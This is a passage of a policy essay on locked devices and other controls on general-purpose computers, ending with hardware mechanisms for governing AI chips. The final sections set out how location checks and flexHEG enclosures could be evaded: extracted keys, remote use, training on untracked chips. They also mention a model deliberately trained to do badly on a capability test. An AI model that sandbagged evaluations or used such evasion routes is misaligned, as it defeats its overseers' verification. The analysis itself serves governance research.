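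India's telecoms department ordered phone makers on 28 November 2025 to preinstall a state app, Sanchar Saathi, within 90 days. The app helps people block stolen phones and report fraud. The order also required manufacturers to ensure that users could not disable the app's functions. Opposition politicians called it a surveillance tool, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, saying that people were already downloading the app voluntarily. Millions had done so, which suggests that people objected more to being forced to have the app than to the app itself.

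### 3D printers that refuse gun parts

A 3D printer can make parts for a gun that has no serial number. American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The figures don't show how many came from printers. New York and California have passed laws requiring printers to check each design and refuse those that resemble gun parts. Neither requirement is in force yet.

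New York's governor signed the state's 3D-printer law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget (LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026)). It also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts out of solid material, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. A year after that, nobody may sell a printer in New York without the blocking technology, so the ban can hardly begin before 2029. It won't begin at all while the working group considers the technology unfeasible. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts only gunsmiths with both state and federal licences.

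California's act, signed on 26 September 2026, depends on a private standards body, ASTM International. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the state's justice department has two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later (GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026)). If the department took the full two years, the ban would probably start between 2030 and 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Printers used only for film and theatre props are exempt. Earlier drafts would have made it a crime to disable the blocking to make guns, but legislators removed this provision (CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026)).

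Neither state exempts open-source software, which runs many hobby printers and is "highly unlikely to incorporate any such checking", according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*. The bans apply to sales, so an owner could still replace her printer's software. But New York's working group must recommend safeguards against circumvention. If these require software that owners can't change, manufacturers could no longer use Marlin, a popular program licensed under GPLv3, because that licence entitles buyers to install modified versions.

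Supporters can point to real cases. Everytown's *Leading the Way* describes 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb the technology was ready. But the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, told Lieb "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The EFF pointed out that criminals can also build a printer from widely available equipment.

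Rory Mir of the EFF gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Even a small error rate would affect many people. Suppose Californians run 10 million print jobs a year, and 1,000 of them make gun parts. A detector that catches all 1,000 but wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 harmless jobs would block about 10,000 harmless jobs a year.

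### Operating systems that report a user's age

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to collect the user's age or date of birth during account setup and to provide apps, on request, with the user's age bracket, which is one of four. Violations carry penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child, or up to $7,500 if intentional.

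As signed, the act covers anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system on any general-purpose computing device, and it does not exempt open-source software. A volunteer who publishes a version of Linux could therefore be responsible for adding the feature. In March 2026 a sponsor of a similar bill in Colorado suggested excluding open-source software, after talking to the head of a company that sells Linux PCs.

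This act needs no lock, because it relies on the age that a parent or user enters. Changing Linux to report a false age achieves no more than typing a false birthday. A law that required verified ages would be much more restrictive, because app developers would need evidence that nobody had altered the operating system, which would give them a reason to demand remote attestation.

### Banknotes

One restriction on general-purpose machines, a block on copying banknotes, has lasted for more than twenty years. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and some detect them by a pattern of five small rings that central banks print on many notes. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn described this pattern in 2002. Since the version released in 2003, Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening detailed images of many notes, using detection software that a group of central banks developed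 and offered to manufacturers.

Manufacturers adopted that software voluntarily because it cost them little and no copier company wanted a reputation for helping counterfeiters. Most users never encounter it, and designers who need a picture of a banknote can usually get one from the central bank.

The detection doesn't stop counterfeiters who use printing presses, old equipment or editors without it, such as the open-source program GIMP. In the United States, the share of counterfeits made with computers and printers rose from about 1% in 1995 to roughly half by 2005, as good printers became cheap. Detection probably deters the office worker tempted to copy a $20 note, and central banks rely on watermarks, special paper and the police to stop other counterfeiters.

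### How the cases compare

| Case | Devices covered | Target | Industry's position | Cost to ordinary users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollings bill | Nearly all digital hardware and software | Any unauthorised copying | Studios for, computer companies against | Potentially very high | No vote |
| Broadcast flag | Digital television receivers | Redistribution of marked programmes | Studios for, device makers divided | Moderate | Struck down in 2005 |
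| ATSC 3.0 encryption | Receivers for the new format | Copying and retransmission | Broadcasters for, some device makers against | Low until the older signal ends | In use |
| Clipper | Phones and other encryption devices | Suspects' messages | Mostly against | Loss of privacy | Abandoned |
| Green Dam | New PCs | Pornography and political material | Foreign manufacturers against | High, because of its security flaws | Dropped for home users |
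| India's app | New phones | Stolen phones and fraud | Apple reportedly against | Possible loss of privacy | Withdrawn within a week |
| 3D-printer laws | 3D printers and, in New York, cutting machines | Guns and their parts | Divided | Wrongly refused jobs | Passed, not yet in force |
| California's age signal | General-purpose operating systems | Users' ages | Google and Meta for, many Linux developers against | Low | Due to start in January 2027 |
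| Banknote detection | Colour copiers and some software | Images of banknotes | Voluntary adoption | Almost none | In use |

Manufacturers or broadcasters support the two controls in use, and neither control began with a law that forced it on every device. But the broadcast flag failed despite industry support, and with so few cases it is hard to separate the effect of a narrow target from that of low cost.

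Gun parts are almost as specific a target as banknotes but much harder to detect. Central banks put marks on their notes for machines to find, and a counterfeiter who removes the marks makes a less convincing note. Someone who publishes a gun design can keep changing it until it passes the detector. For example, he might add a block of plastic that the buyer cuts off after printing, leaving a working part.

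## The case against locked computers, and whether users accept them

New York's and California's 3D-printer laws fit a prediction Doctorow made in his 2011 talk, that the film and record companies would be only the first of many groups to demand computers that refuse to run certain programs. Other critics had made related arguments since 2002. Enough time has passed to check these predictions and to compare the critics' fears with what owners of locked devices say and do.

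### Doctorow's argument in five premises

1. Lawmakers can take a feature out of a car, but nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones.
2. Manufacturers therefore sell a complete computer with added software that overrules its owner. Doctorow calls this "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".
3. Copyright is a minor cause. People with more serious worries, such as radios that could disrupt air traffic control or machines that could make weapons or organisms, will ask for the same thing and have more influence than Hollywood.
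4. The controls will fail at their aim, because one expert can break a lock and turn the method into a program that anyone can use.
5. The controls will do harm anyway. They have to hide from the owner and resist her attempts to stop them, and whoever runs them can use the same powers for surveillance and censorship.

He concluded that people must be able to see what their devices are running and stop it. One of his examples was a school district near Philadelphia that gave students laptops with remote-control software and used it to photograph them thousands of times, including at home.

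The first premise is sound, as Turing's work shows. The second is truer of some locks than others. "Spyware" is a good description of the hidden software on Sony BMG's CDs, but not of the iPhone's start-up checks, which Apple explains openly and which don't monitor what the owner does.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Doctorow said that bans on programs would be "wholly ineffective", which is true if a lock has to stop everyone. But many locks only have to stop most people, and the Nintendo Switch's lock still did that after hackers had broken it.

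He also admitted that some future programs would "even freak me out". His fourth premise is strongest for these programs. If one person with a dangerous program can do serious harm, a lock that stops 99% of people is not enough. But the danger remains, and he offered no other way to deal with it in the talk.

### Power, obedience and lost inventions

Anderson worried most about whoever would run the servers, certificates and lists behind trusted computing. He compared the arrangement to making everyone use the same bank, accountant or lawyer. His main example was a law firm that receives protected documents from a thousand clients. To switch from Microsoft Office to a rival, the firm would need each client's permission to open the documents in the new program.

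Suppose each permission takes an hour of work at $100 an hour, and the move would have cost the firm $50,000 without the protection. The protection raises the cost of leaving to $150,000. Microsoft could then charge the firm almost $150,000 more in total than its rival would, and the firm still would not gain by switching. According to Anderson, economists had concluded that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to leave. He expected established companies to gain at the expense of small developers who needed access to those companies' file formats.

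Stallman's main question in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002, with later postscripts) was whose orders a computer follows. He imagined an employee whose boss e-mails her to shred documents that auditors need. She forwards the message to a reporter, whose computer cannot open it. He thought the claims made for trusted computing were "often correct, just not important", because other methods could provide the same benefits without taking control from the owner. He also argued that people could resist only together, because someone who refused alone would just lose access to the documents everyone else was using.

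In a 2015 postscript, Stallman added that people living under an oppressive power need to be able to lie about what their computers run, which Owner Override would have allowed. His principle that a computer should obey its owner in everything works well when only the owner is affected, but it is less convincing for an online game, where such a computer will also help her cheat the other players.

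The law professor Jonathan Zittrain worried that locked computers would prevent future inventions. *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008) compares the Apple II, a 1977 computer that ran anyone's programs, with the first iPhone, which ran only Apple's. In an interview with Chang, Zittrain called a technology "generative" if a broad range of people can change it in ways its maker didn't anticipate. The opposite is a "tethered appliance", which the seller still controls after the sale. He put much of the blame for the move toward locked devices on the openness of PCs, which had let in viruses and spam as well as good programs. If security got worse, he expected ordinary users to ask for locks themselves.

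*Zittrain's Future of the Internet reviewed* (2008), from the Internet Governance Project, praised Zittrain's account of the problem but found "generativity" too vague to guide policy. A critic writing for the Technology Liberation Front said he had set up a false choice, since open and locked devices could exist side by side, as they now do. Developers also made more than nine million submissions to Apple's store in 2025, which shows that a locked phone can attract outside invention. That count excludes apps that developers never wrote because they expected Apple to refuse them, and nobody has a good way to count those.

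### Replies from IBM and from a friend of the cause

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), David Safford replied to an early version of Anderson's FAQ. Safford worked for IBM Research but said the views were his own. He accused the critics of conflating the security chip, Microsoft's Palladium project and DRM.

Anderson had written that the chip takes control when a PC starts, and checks and runs each stage. Safford, who had the chip in his own computer, answered that it runs nothing and only responds to requests. The specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. The chip also had little protection against an owner with the right tools, so it would have been a poor choice for DRM. Safford thought DRM was "stupid" and could never work, but he argued that blaming the chip for it was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

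He was right about the TPM, which Anderson was calling a passive component by August 2003. In 2015 Stallman wrote that it had been "a total failure" as a basis for DRM and was harmless in its current uses.

But Safford's reassurance depended partly on business decisions. In 2002 IBM kept no record of its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to, so strangers could not verify that a chip was genuine. TPM makers now issue certificates for these keys, and Call of Duty uses attestation to check players' PCs. The chip itself still doesn't block anything, but other companies can refuse people based on its attestation.

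EFF-Austin, a Texas digital-rights group that Doctorow once helped to direct, gave a different reply. Its *Not a war on computing* argues that the larger change is that data and processing are moving from people's own machines to companies' data centres. Someone who loses a Chromebook can log in on another and find everything there, but the company holds all their data. The group called this centralisation "the real battle ground". The group also thought that cars and aircraft need signed software because lives depend on them.

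A person who fully controls her laptop still has no control over the server that stores her photographs. But whoever controls the server can also limit what she does with the laptop, because a company that runs a service can demand attestation from the laptop before letting it connect. The more people depend on such services, the more they lose if they are denied access.

### Sixteen predictions

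The critics hedged many of their predictions with "may" or "could", but the scores below depend only on whether the predicted event has happened.

| Prediction | PCs | Phones and other devices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stallman, 2002: owners may be unable to install free operating systems | Most can install Linux | iPhones and many Android phones refuse other systems | Partly borne out |
| Stallman, 2002: every program may need the system maker's approval | Not needed | Needed on iPhones; Android has begun to require registered developers, with exceptions | Partly borne out |
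| Stallman, 2002: people will still release unprotected copies of films | They do | They do | Borne out |
| Stallman, 2002: e-mails and documents that expire or that outsiders can't open | Some companies use them | Disappearing messages are common, but need no special hardware | Partly borne out |
| Anderson, 2003: the security chip will move into the main processor | Common | Common | Borne out |
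| Anderson, 2003: by 2008, the cost of switching trusted computing off may be intolerable | Few owners would have noticed | Hardly relevant in 2008 | Wrong |
| Anderson, 2003: in ten years, online payment may be inconvenient without a trusted platform | Card payments still work in any major browser | Some payment apps refuse uncertified systems, but this came later | Partly borne out |
| Anderson, 2003: Microsoft could stop rival programs from opening Word files | Rivals open ordinary Word files | Same | Wrong |
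| Anderson, 2003: people will rent software that stops working when they stop paying | Common, mostly through online accounts | Same | Borne out |
| Anderson, 2003: courts and governments will have documents deleted from people's machines | No general system | Amazon deleted copies of *1984* from Kindles in 2009, but over a rights problem | Partly borne out |
| Anderson, 2003: young programmers will lose their motivation to write free software | It has flourished | It runs on billions of devices, many of them locked | Wrong |
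| Zittrain, 2008: fear will lead users to prefer locked devices | Most PCs stayed open | Locked phones became dominant, though safety was only one reason | Partly borne out |
| Zittrain, 2008: locks will give governments new means of control | Little change in most countries | Apple removes apps on governments' orders | Borne out |
| Doctorow, 2011: groups beyond the entertainment industry will seek locks | Game companies have | So have tractor makers and opponents of printed guns | Borne out |
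| Doctorow, 2011: repressive governments will withhold start-up signatures from systems without surveillance | No known case on ordinary PCs | North Korea's tablets come closest | Wrong so far |
| Doctorow, 2011: copying will never again be as hard as it is now | True for experts | Most people now stream, and can't easily save a film | Partly borne out |

Five of the critics' predictions came true, seven came partly true and four were wrong. They predicted who would want control more accurately than how companies would get it. Companies mostly enforced their rules through app stores, online accounts and phone start-up checks, rather than through the PC chip the critics had expected.

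PCs stayed relatively open largely because people already had programs for them. A Windows PC that rejected those programs would have been hard to sell, and Microsoft couldn't make developers rebuild everything for Palladium. Apple didn't have this problem in 2007 because nobody owned any iPhone programs yet. Steve Jobs presented the iPhone's restrictions on software as an advantage, saying "You don't want your phone to be like a PC" (quoted by Zittrain). Developers had reason to be pleased when Apple opened its store a year later, because it relaxed those restrictions.

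In a 2022 postscript, Stallman wrote that the threat he had described in 2002 was now "terrifyingly real", and gave two reasons. One was that TPM 2.0 supports attestation. Earlier TPMs could sign reports too, but by 2022 most new PCs contained a TPM. The other reason, a better example, was that some banking apps block GrapheneOS.

### How many people go outside the official store

The best evidence on users comes from Britain, where the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), funded Accent's *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025). Accent wrote to 34,985 randomly chosen addresses in March 2025 and offered £10 or £15 for a response. 2,851 smartphone owners completed the survey. The response rate of 7.6% is low, but a random sample is still much better than a poll that anyone can join.

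Accent asked 1,257 Android owners whether they had downloaded an app "directly from a website (also known as 'sideloading')". Of these, 26% had done so on their current phone, 31% knew they could but hadn't, and 43% hadn't known they could. Google Play was the most-used method for 92%, and sideloading for 2%. The 26% may be too high, because some people seem to have misunderstood the question. About one in eight of those who said they sideloaded explained that this method "was on my phone when I got it".

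Among those who knew about sideloading and hadn't tried it, 48% said they hadn't needed it and 26% were worried about the security of their data. People who did sideload mostly mentioned convenience or a wider choice of apps.

Enthusiasts behave very differently. Android Authority's *Survey shows something bigger than sideloading is bothering Android users* (2026) reports that only 18% of over 7,300 reader votes fully supported Google's new process for unverified apps. In another of the site's polls, with 3,661 votes, 43% said they sideloaded regularly (Android Authority). These readers know the subject well, but their answers are a poor guide to what most owners want.

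Figures on jailbreaking are older and rougher. In early 2013, the operator of Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken iPhones and iPads, counted about 23 million devices. Apple had sold some 500 million by then. Apple has since closed many of the flaws that jailbreaks relied on and added some of the features people wanted them for. Jailbreaking is also a nuisance. Forrester's *The Impact Of Apple's Sideloading Philosophy On Developers* describes jailbreaks that require a Mac, some of which need the phone to stay connected to a computer while it starts. A low rate of jailbreaking therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone is content with a locked device.

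iPhone owners can also get unapproved apps without jailbreaking. *iOSModZoo*, a study from Cambridge, found 89 unofficial markets that offer them. Three of these reported 1.12 billion downloads between them, though one person can account for many downloads. Of the modified apps the researchers collected from the nine most popular markets, 29% were pirated copies of paid apps. Many others unlocked subscriptions or in-game items for free. Some of the demand for unapproved software is plainly a demand for not paying, which Apple and developers have good reason to resist.

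### What people say about safety, and what they would pay

The results of safety surveys depend heavily on who wrote the questions. ACT | The App Association's *App Store Safety and Standards Disintegration* (2022) reports an online poll of 2,210 American adults, 58% of whom included security or safety when asked to choose up to two most important factors in downloading an app. The question is fair and the result is believable.

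Later in the poll, respondents were told that security experts feared the effects of bills before Congress, and then asked whether they wanted a law that would "eliminate or lower security standards". Hardly anyone would say yes to a question worded that way. The association's slides give both 76% and 81% as the share opposed. Apple provided more than half of the association's sponsorship income in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*.

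Meta, which had an interest in distributing apps itself, paid for a study on the other side. *What regulators need to know about third-party app installers* (Feldman and Gardner, 2024) describes an Ipsos poll of at least 800 adults in each of four countries. Ipsos asked, "are you aware of other ways to download an app on your phone?" About three quarters of American and British respondents said no. That is much higher than Accent's 43%, partly because Ipsos included iPhone owners, who had few other ways to download apps, and didn't describe sideloading to people first.

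Ipsos then randomly assigned people to an official store, a simple installation from Facebook or Amazon, or a longer one with warnings and a change of settings (Ipsos (2024)). People who saw the warnings felt no better informed than those who didn't. In separate interviews, a 74-year-old Briton described "freaking out" at the warnings, and some others said they would have given up. Feldman and Gardner concluded that regulators should limit such warnings. But the survey measured whether people felt informed, not whether they could recognise a dangerous app, and both companies in the test were household names. Warnings that needlessly scare people away from Amazon's store may still save someone's money when the app comes from a fake bank.

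People's accounts of their own caution are also unreliable. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) describes an experiment with 60 participants, in which 79.6% said they had at some point refused to install an app because of the permissions it requested. During the experiment, this happened once. Participants looked at the permissions before only 7% of installations.

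Evidence on willingness to pay for openness comes mostly from films and music. In a 2002 Jupiter Research survey of 1,700 online consumers, 41% said they would pay more for films they could copy, according to InternetNews' *Buyers Would Pay More to Copy Digital Music*. Survey respondents didn't have to spend any money, so actual prices are better evidence. Erickson, Perez and Sinha (2017) compared the Amazon prices of 277 DVD players. Players that could open Xvid files, a format people often used for copied films, sold for more, but players that accepted discs from every region didn't. Buyers seem to have paid for an open feature they expected to use rather than for openness in general, although the more expensive players may also have been better in other ways.

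A third approach estimates demand from people's answers about different versions of a product. Copyright Evidence's *Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010)* describes two such surveys of more than 2,000 students at one American university. The researchers estimated that removing DRM from music downloads would, on balance, raise sellers' profits and benefit customers, according to the abstract quoted by OSnews. Students in 2007 and 2008 were unusually keen on downloads, but record companies did drop DRM from most downloads soon afterwards.

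AppleInsider's *Users demand a big discount to pay for subscriptions* reports a May 2025 survey of American iPhone owners for the bank Morgan Stanley. 28% said they were extremely likely to buy an app directly from its developer's website if the price were the same, and 20% said they were somewhat likely to. Nearly half were therefore at least open to buying outside Apple's store even without a discount, far more than have ever tried to.

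Optional strict modes would be a good test of the demand for locks, but few usage figures are public. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, disables many features to protect people from expensive spyware. Apple says most people will never need it, so low use would prove little about demand. Windows 10 S, the forerunner of S mode, is more informative because it was on by default and owners could leave it. Internal Microsoft figures leaked in early 2018 suggested that about 60% of people who bought it on other manufacturers' PCs kept it. Some may have been happy with Microsoft's store, and others may not have known they could switch.

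### When a purchase counts as acceptance

Michael Grothaus, a journalist who interviewed Apple's head of user privacy, answered people who dislike the iPhone's restrictions with "Do you want sideloading? Your choice is Android" (quoted by Forrester). About half of British smartphone owners have an iPhone. Their choice would be strong evidence that they accept the restriction on sideloading if they all knew about it and could easily have bought an equally good phone without it.

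Many of them probably didn't know. 43% of Android owners are unaware that their own phones allow sideloading, and iPhone owners are unlikely to be better informed about a feature they don't have. Accent also showed people 19 possible reasons for choosing their phone. Among iPhone owners, 57% picked the brand and 17% picked the range and quality of apps they could install. None of the 19 reasons concerned where apps could come from, so the survey can't show how many people considered it.

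Buyers also have few alternatives. BlackBerry, Symbian and Windows phones have all disappeared, and the CMA's *Market outcomes* treats a phone purchase as a choice of a whole ecosystem. Suppose a buyer thinks the iPhone's camera and its connection to her laptop are worth $200 more to her than Android's equivalents, and would pay $80 for the freedom to install any app. She buys the iPhone. Her purchase shows only that she values that freedom at less than $200, and she might still pay $80 more for an iPhone without the restriction. Apple doesn't sell one in Britain, and the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) says developers there can reach Apple's customers only through its store.

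Switching later is even harder. Four in five iPhone owners in Accent's survey had at least one other Apple device. Among those who had thought about moving to Android and stayed, half said they stayed mainly because of an obstacle, most often the fear of losing photographs and other data. Even so, the restriction evidently doesn't put many people off, since 11% of current iPhone owners had come from Android with their latest phone, while only 5% of Android owners had come from an iPhone.

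Android is a better test, because owners can leave Google Play without buying another phone. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Apple and Google, suggested to the CMA that few people use other stores because Google's is good enough. The Coalition for App Fairness, which Epic and Spotify helped to found, argued that no rival store can attract enough iPhone users to interest developers, because Apple allows none. Each group is right about the system it describes. Most Android users who know about sideloading have felt no need for it or have other reservations. But the CMA (2025) also heard that Google's warnings discourage people, so the choice isn't quite free on Android either. By the same test, Battlefield 6 players' consent to kernel software means more than an iPhone purchase does.

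### Scam victims and people who need unapproved software

Most owners would hardly notice whether their computer was strictly locked. The dispute mainly affects two minorities: people a scammer might persuade to install a malicious app, and people who depend on software that no official store carries.

Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* argues that sideloading would also harm people who never want it. For example, companies that depend on advertising could distribute their apps outside the store to escape its privacy rules, and their users would have to follow. That could happen, but Android has allowed sideloading for years and nearly all the largest developers have stayed in Google Play. Sideloading poses a more serious danger to scam victims.

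Suppose 10 million people own a certain phone, and scammers use unapproved apps to steal $1,000 a year from each of 10,000 owners, or $10 million in total. A complete ban on such apps would prevent 80% of the theft, saving $8 million a year. Suppose also that 2% of owners, or 200,000 people, depend on unapproved apps, and that losing them would cost each person $100 a year. Their total loss would be $20 million a year, so the ban would do more harm than good. It would be worthwhile only if fewer than 80,000 people needed the apps.

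A one-day wait that each owner goes through once could replace the ban. If it prevented only half the theft, it would save $5 million. If the wait cost each of the 200,000 people $5 in inconvenience, the total cost would be $1 million. The wait would stop less theft than the ban, but it would leave owners $4 million better off overall instead of $12 million worse off.

The 2% is the share of British Android owners who mainly sideload, but the other numbers are guesses. If scammers stole five times as much, the ban would save $40 million and cost $20 million. The wait would still do slightly better, with a net gain of $24 million against the ban's $20 million. The ban would do better if victims' losses were higher still, or if scammers learned to keep people deceived for a day.

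The losses also fall unevenly, which totals don't show. A pensioner can lose her life savings to one malicious app. A Russian who can't install a VPN may lose his only source of uncensored news, and that loss is hard to value at $100. Neither can compensate the other, so it makes sense to look for rules that treat them differently. A strict mode that each owner can choose does this, but the people most at risk are probably the least likely to find it in the settings.

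A strict default that takes time to switch off reaches more users. Windows 10 S suggests that many people will leave such a default on, while those who need other software can switch it off. That option protects them only as long as the manufacturer offers it, and an owner who bought her phone because of it cannot make the manufacturer keep it.

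## What the record suggests for overseeing computation

Doctorow left open what to do about truly dangerous programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed a broader version of that problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn when none can be put back. One day somebody may draw a technology that makes mass destruction cheap and easy. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, and one person in a million wanted to, a system that stopped 99% of those roughly 8,000 people would still miss 80. Bostrom argued that a world with such a technology would need far more effective policing and global governance. To show how far this might go, he imagined a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones.

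People who worry about dangerous AI mostly propose the narrower step of monitoring the chips that train the largest models. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons, developers might lose control of a system, and states might rush unreliable AI into their armed forces. They acknowledge that all these risks are still speculative to some degree.

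Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical training run for a leading model uses more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so rules for them need not affect phones or laptops.

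Some laws already depend on the amount of computation used. The European Union, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But regulators rely on the developers' own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

### Location checks, meters and licences

The simplest proposal is for a chip to prove roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses a trusted "landmark" server. If a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, a server in the city sends it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. As in HDCP's distance test, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within about 500 km of the server, and the nearest part of China is more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler can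 delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, because its signals don't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The server method also has limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one company's building from another's nearby. A chip in Kuala Lumpur will also pass the check while a customer in China uses it over the internet. And anyone who extracts the chip's private key can put it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which will pass the check wherever the chip is.

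Regulators could also ask for reports of how much computing a chip has done. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that its engineers designed the counters for debugging and that software can access them. Cloud companies' billing records are available now and give a rougher estimate. In one test, a program identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the program were right 95% of the time about both kinds, the program would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

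A stricter design would make the chip stop when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which checks the licence and can switch off an essential circuit. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks, but the blocks would be spread across the chip's surface with no single barrier around them.

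Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter and cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one. Replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

### How a flexHEG checks a training run

Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip and a guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

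Suppose two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer in one of them uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A check could then work like this:

1. Before the run, both countries inspect the open-source software for the guarantee processors. Each processor has its own signing key, with a certificate that links the key to a genuine enclosure.
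2. During the run, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and ties the count to a hash of the model, so the developer can't attribute the work to a different model.
3. The guarantee processors exchange signed, encrypted counts and add them up. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵.
4. One of them signs a statement that the model with this hash took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statement leaves out the exact total.
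5. The other country checks the signature, the certificates and the hash of the guarantee processors' software.

The second country learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not how it built the model. The countries could also use the guarantee processors to enforce the limit. If the developer carried on at the same speed, its chips would stop on the 145th day.

This is remote attestation with a much better-protected chip. The statement covers only enclosed chips, so a developer could do part of the training on older chips and leave that work out of the count. To prevent this, the countries would have to track their older chips too, or require developers to start training large models on enclosed ones.

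### What a chip can't judge

The guarantee processor can report that a run took 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations and used a particular program, but neither fact shows whether the result is dangerous. A model that predicts the weather and one that helps design a virus might need the same number of operations, and a single biological model might help design both a vaccine and a weapon.

FlexHEGs could provide some evidence of whether a finished model is dangerous by running a standard test on it and signing the score. But a developer might deliberately train its model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this "a very difficult open problem". The hardware could prove that the test had taken place, but experts would still have to design a test that detects the danger.

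Any limit on the number of operations also becomes outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit soon covers many ordinary models. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so some dangerous models fall below the limit.

### The Chip Security Act

Of these proposals, location checks are the closest to becoming law. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee approved it in March 2026. Newsroom America lists three ways to track chips under the bill: inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports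 the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only location verification. The group says elsewhere that inspections would suit data centres that never connect to the internet (CAIS Action Fund).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the MIT Technology Review article to 12 November and reports that Nvidia didn't respond to it.

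Foster has an interest in the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but his account fits the other evidence. In 2025, independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the landmark method has been demonstrated on H100s. The industry's objection is hard to apply to inspections, which are neither new nor untested. It is stronger against the signals, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the method would work against a smuggler.

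Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they might gain business from it. But Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to keep such provisions out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the chips' identity and location. With this requirement, Nvidia went some way towards the bill's aim on its own. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid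 News. The announcement came in the week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), so political pressure probably played a part.

In November the Senate was considering three chip bills for the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to attach three such bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December the combined bill had not been published, and neither house had voted on it.

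### Kill switches

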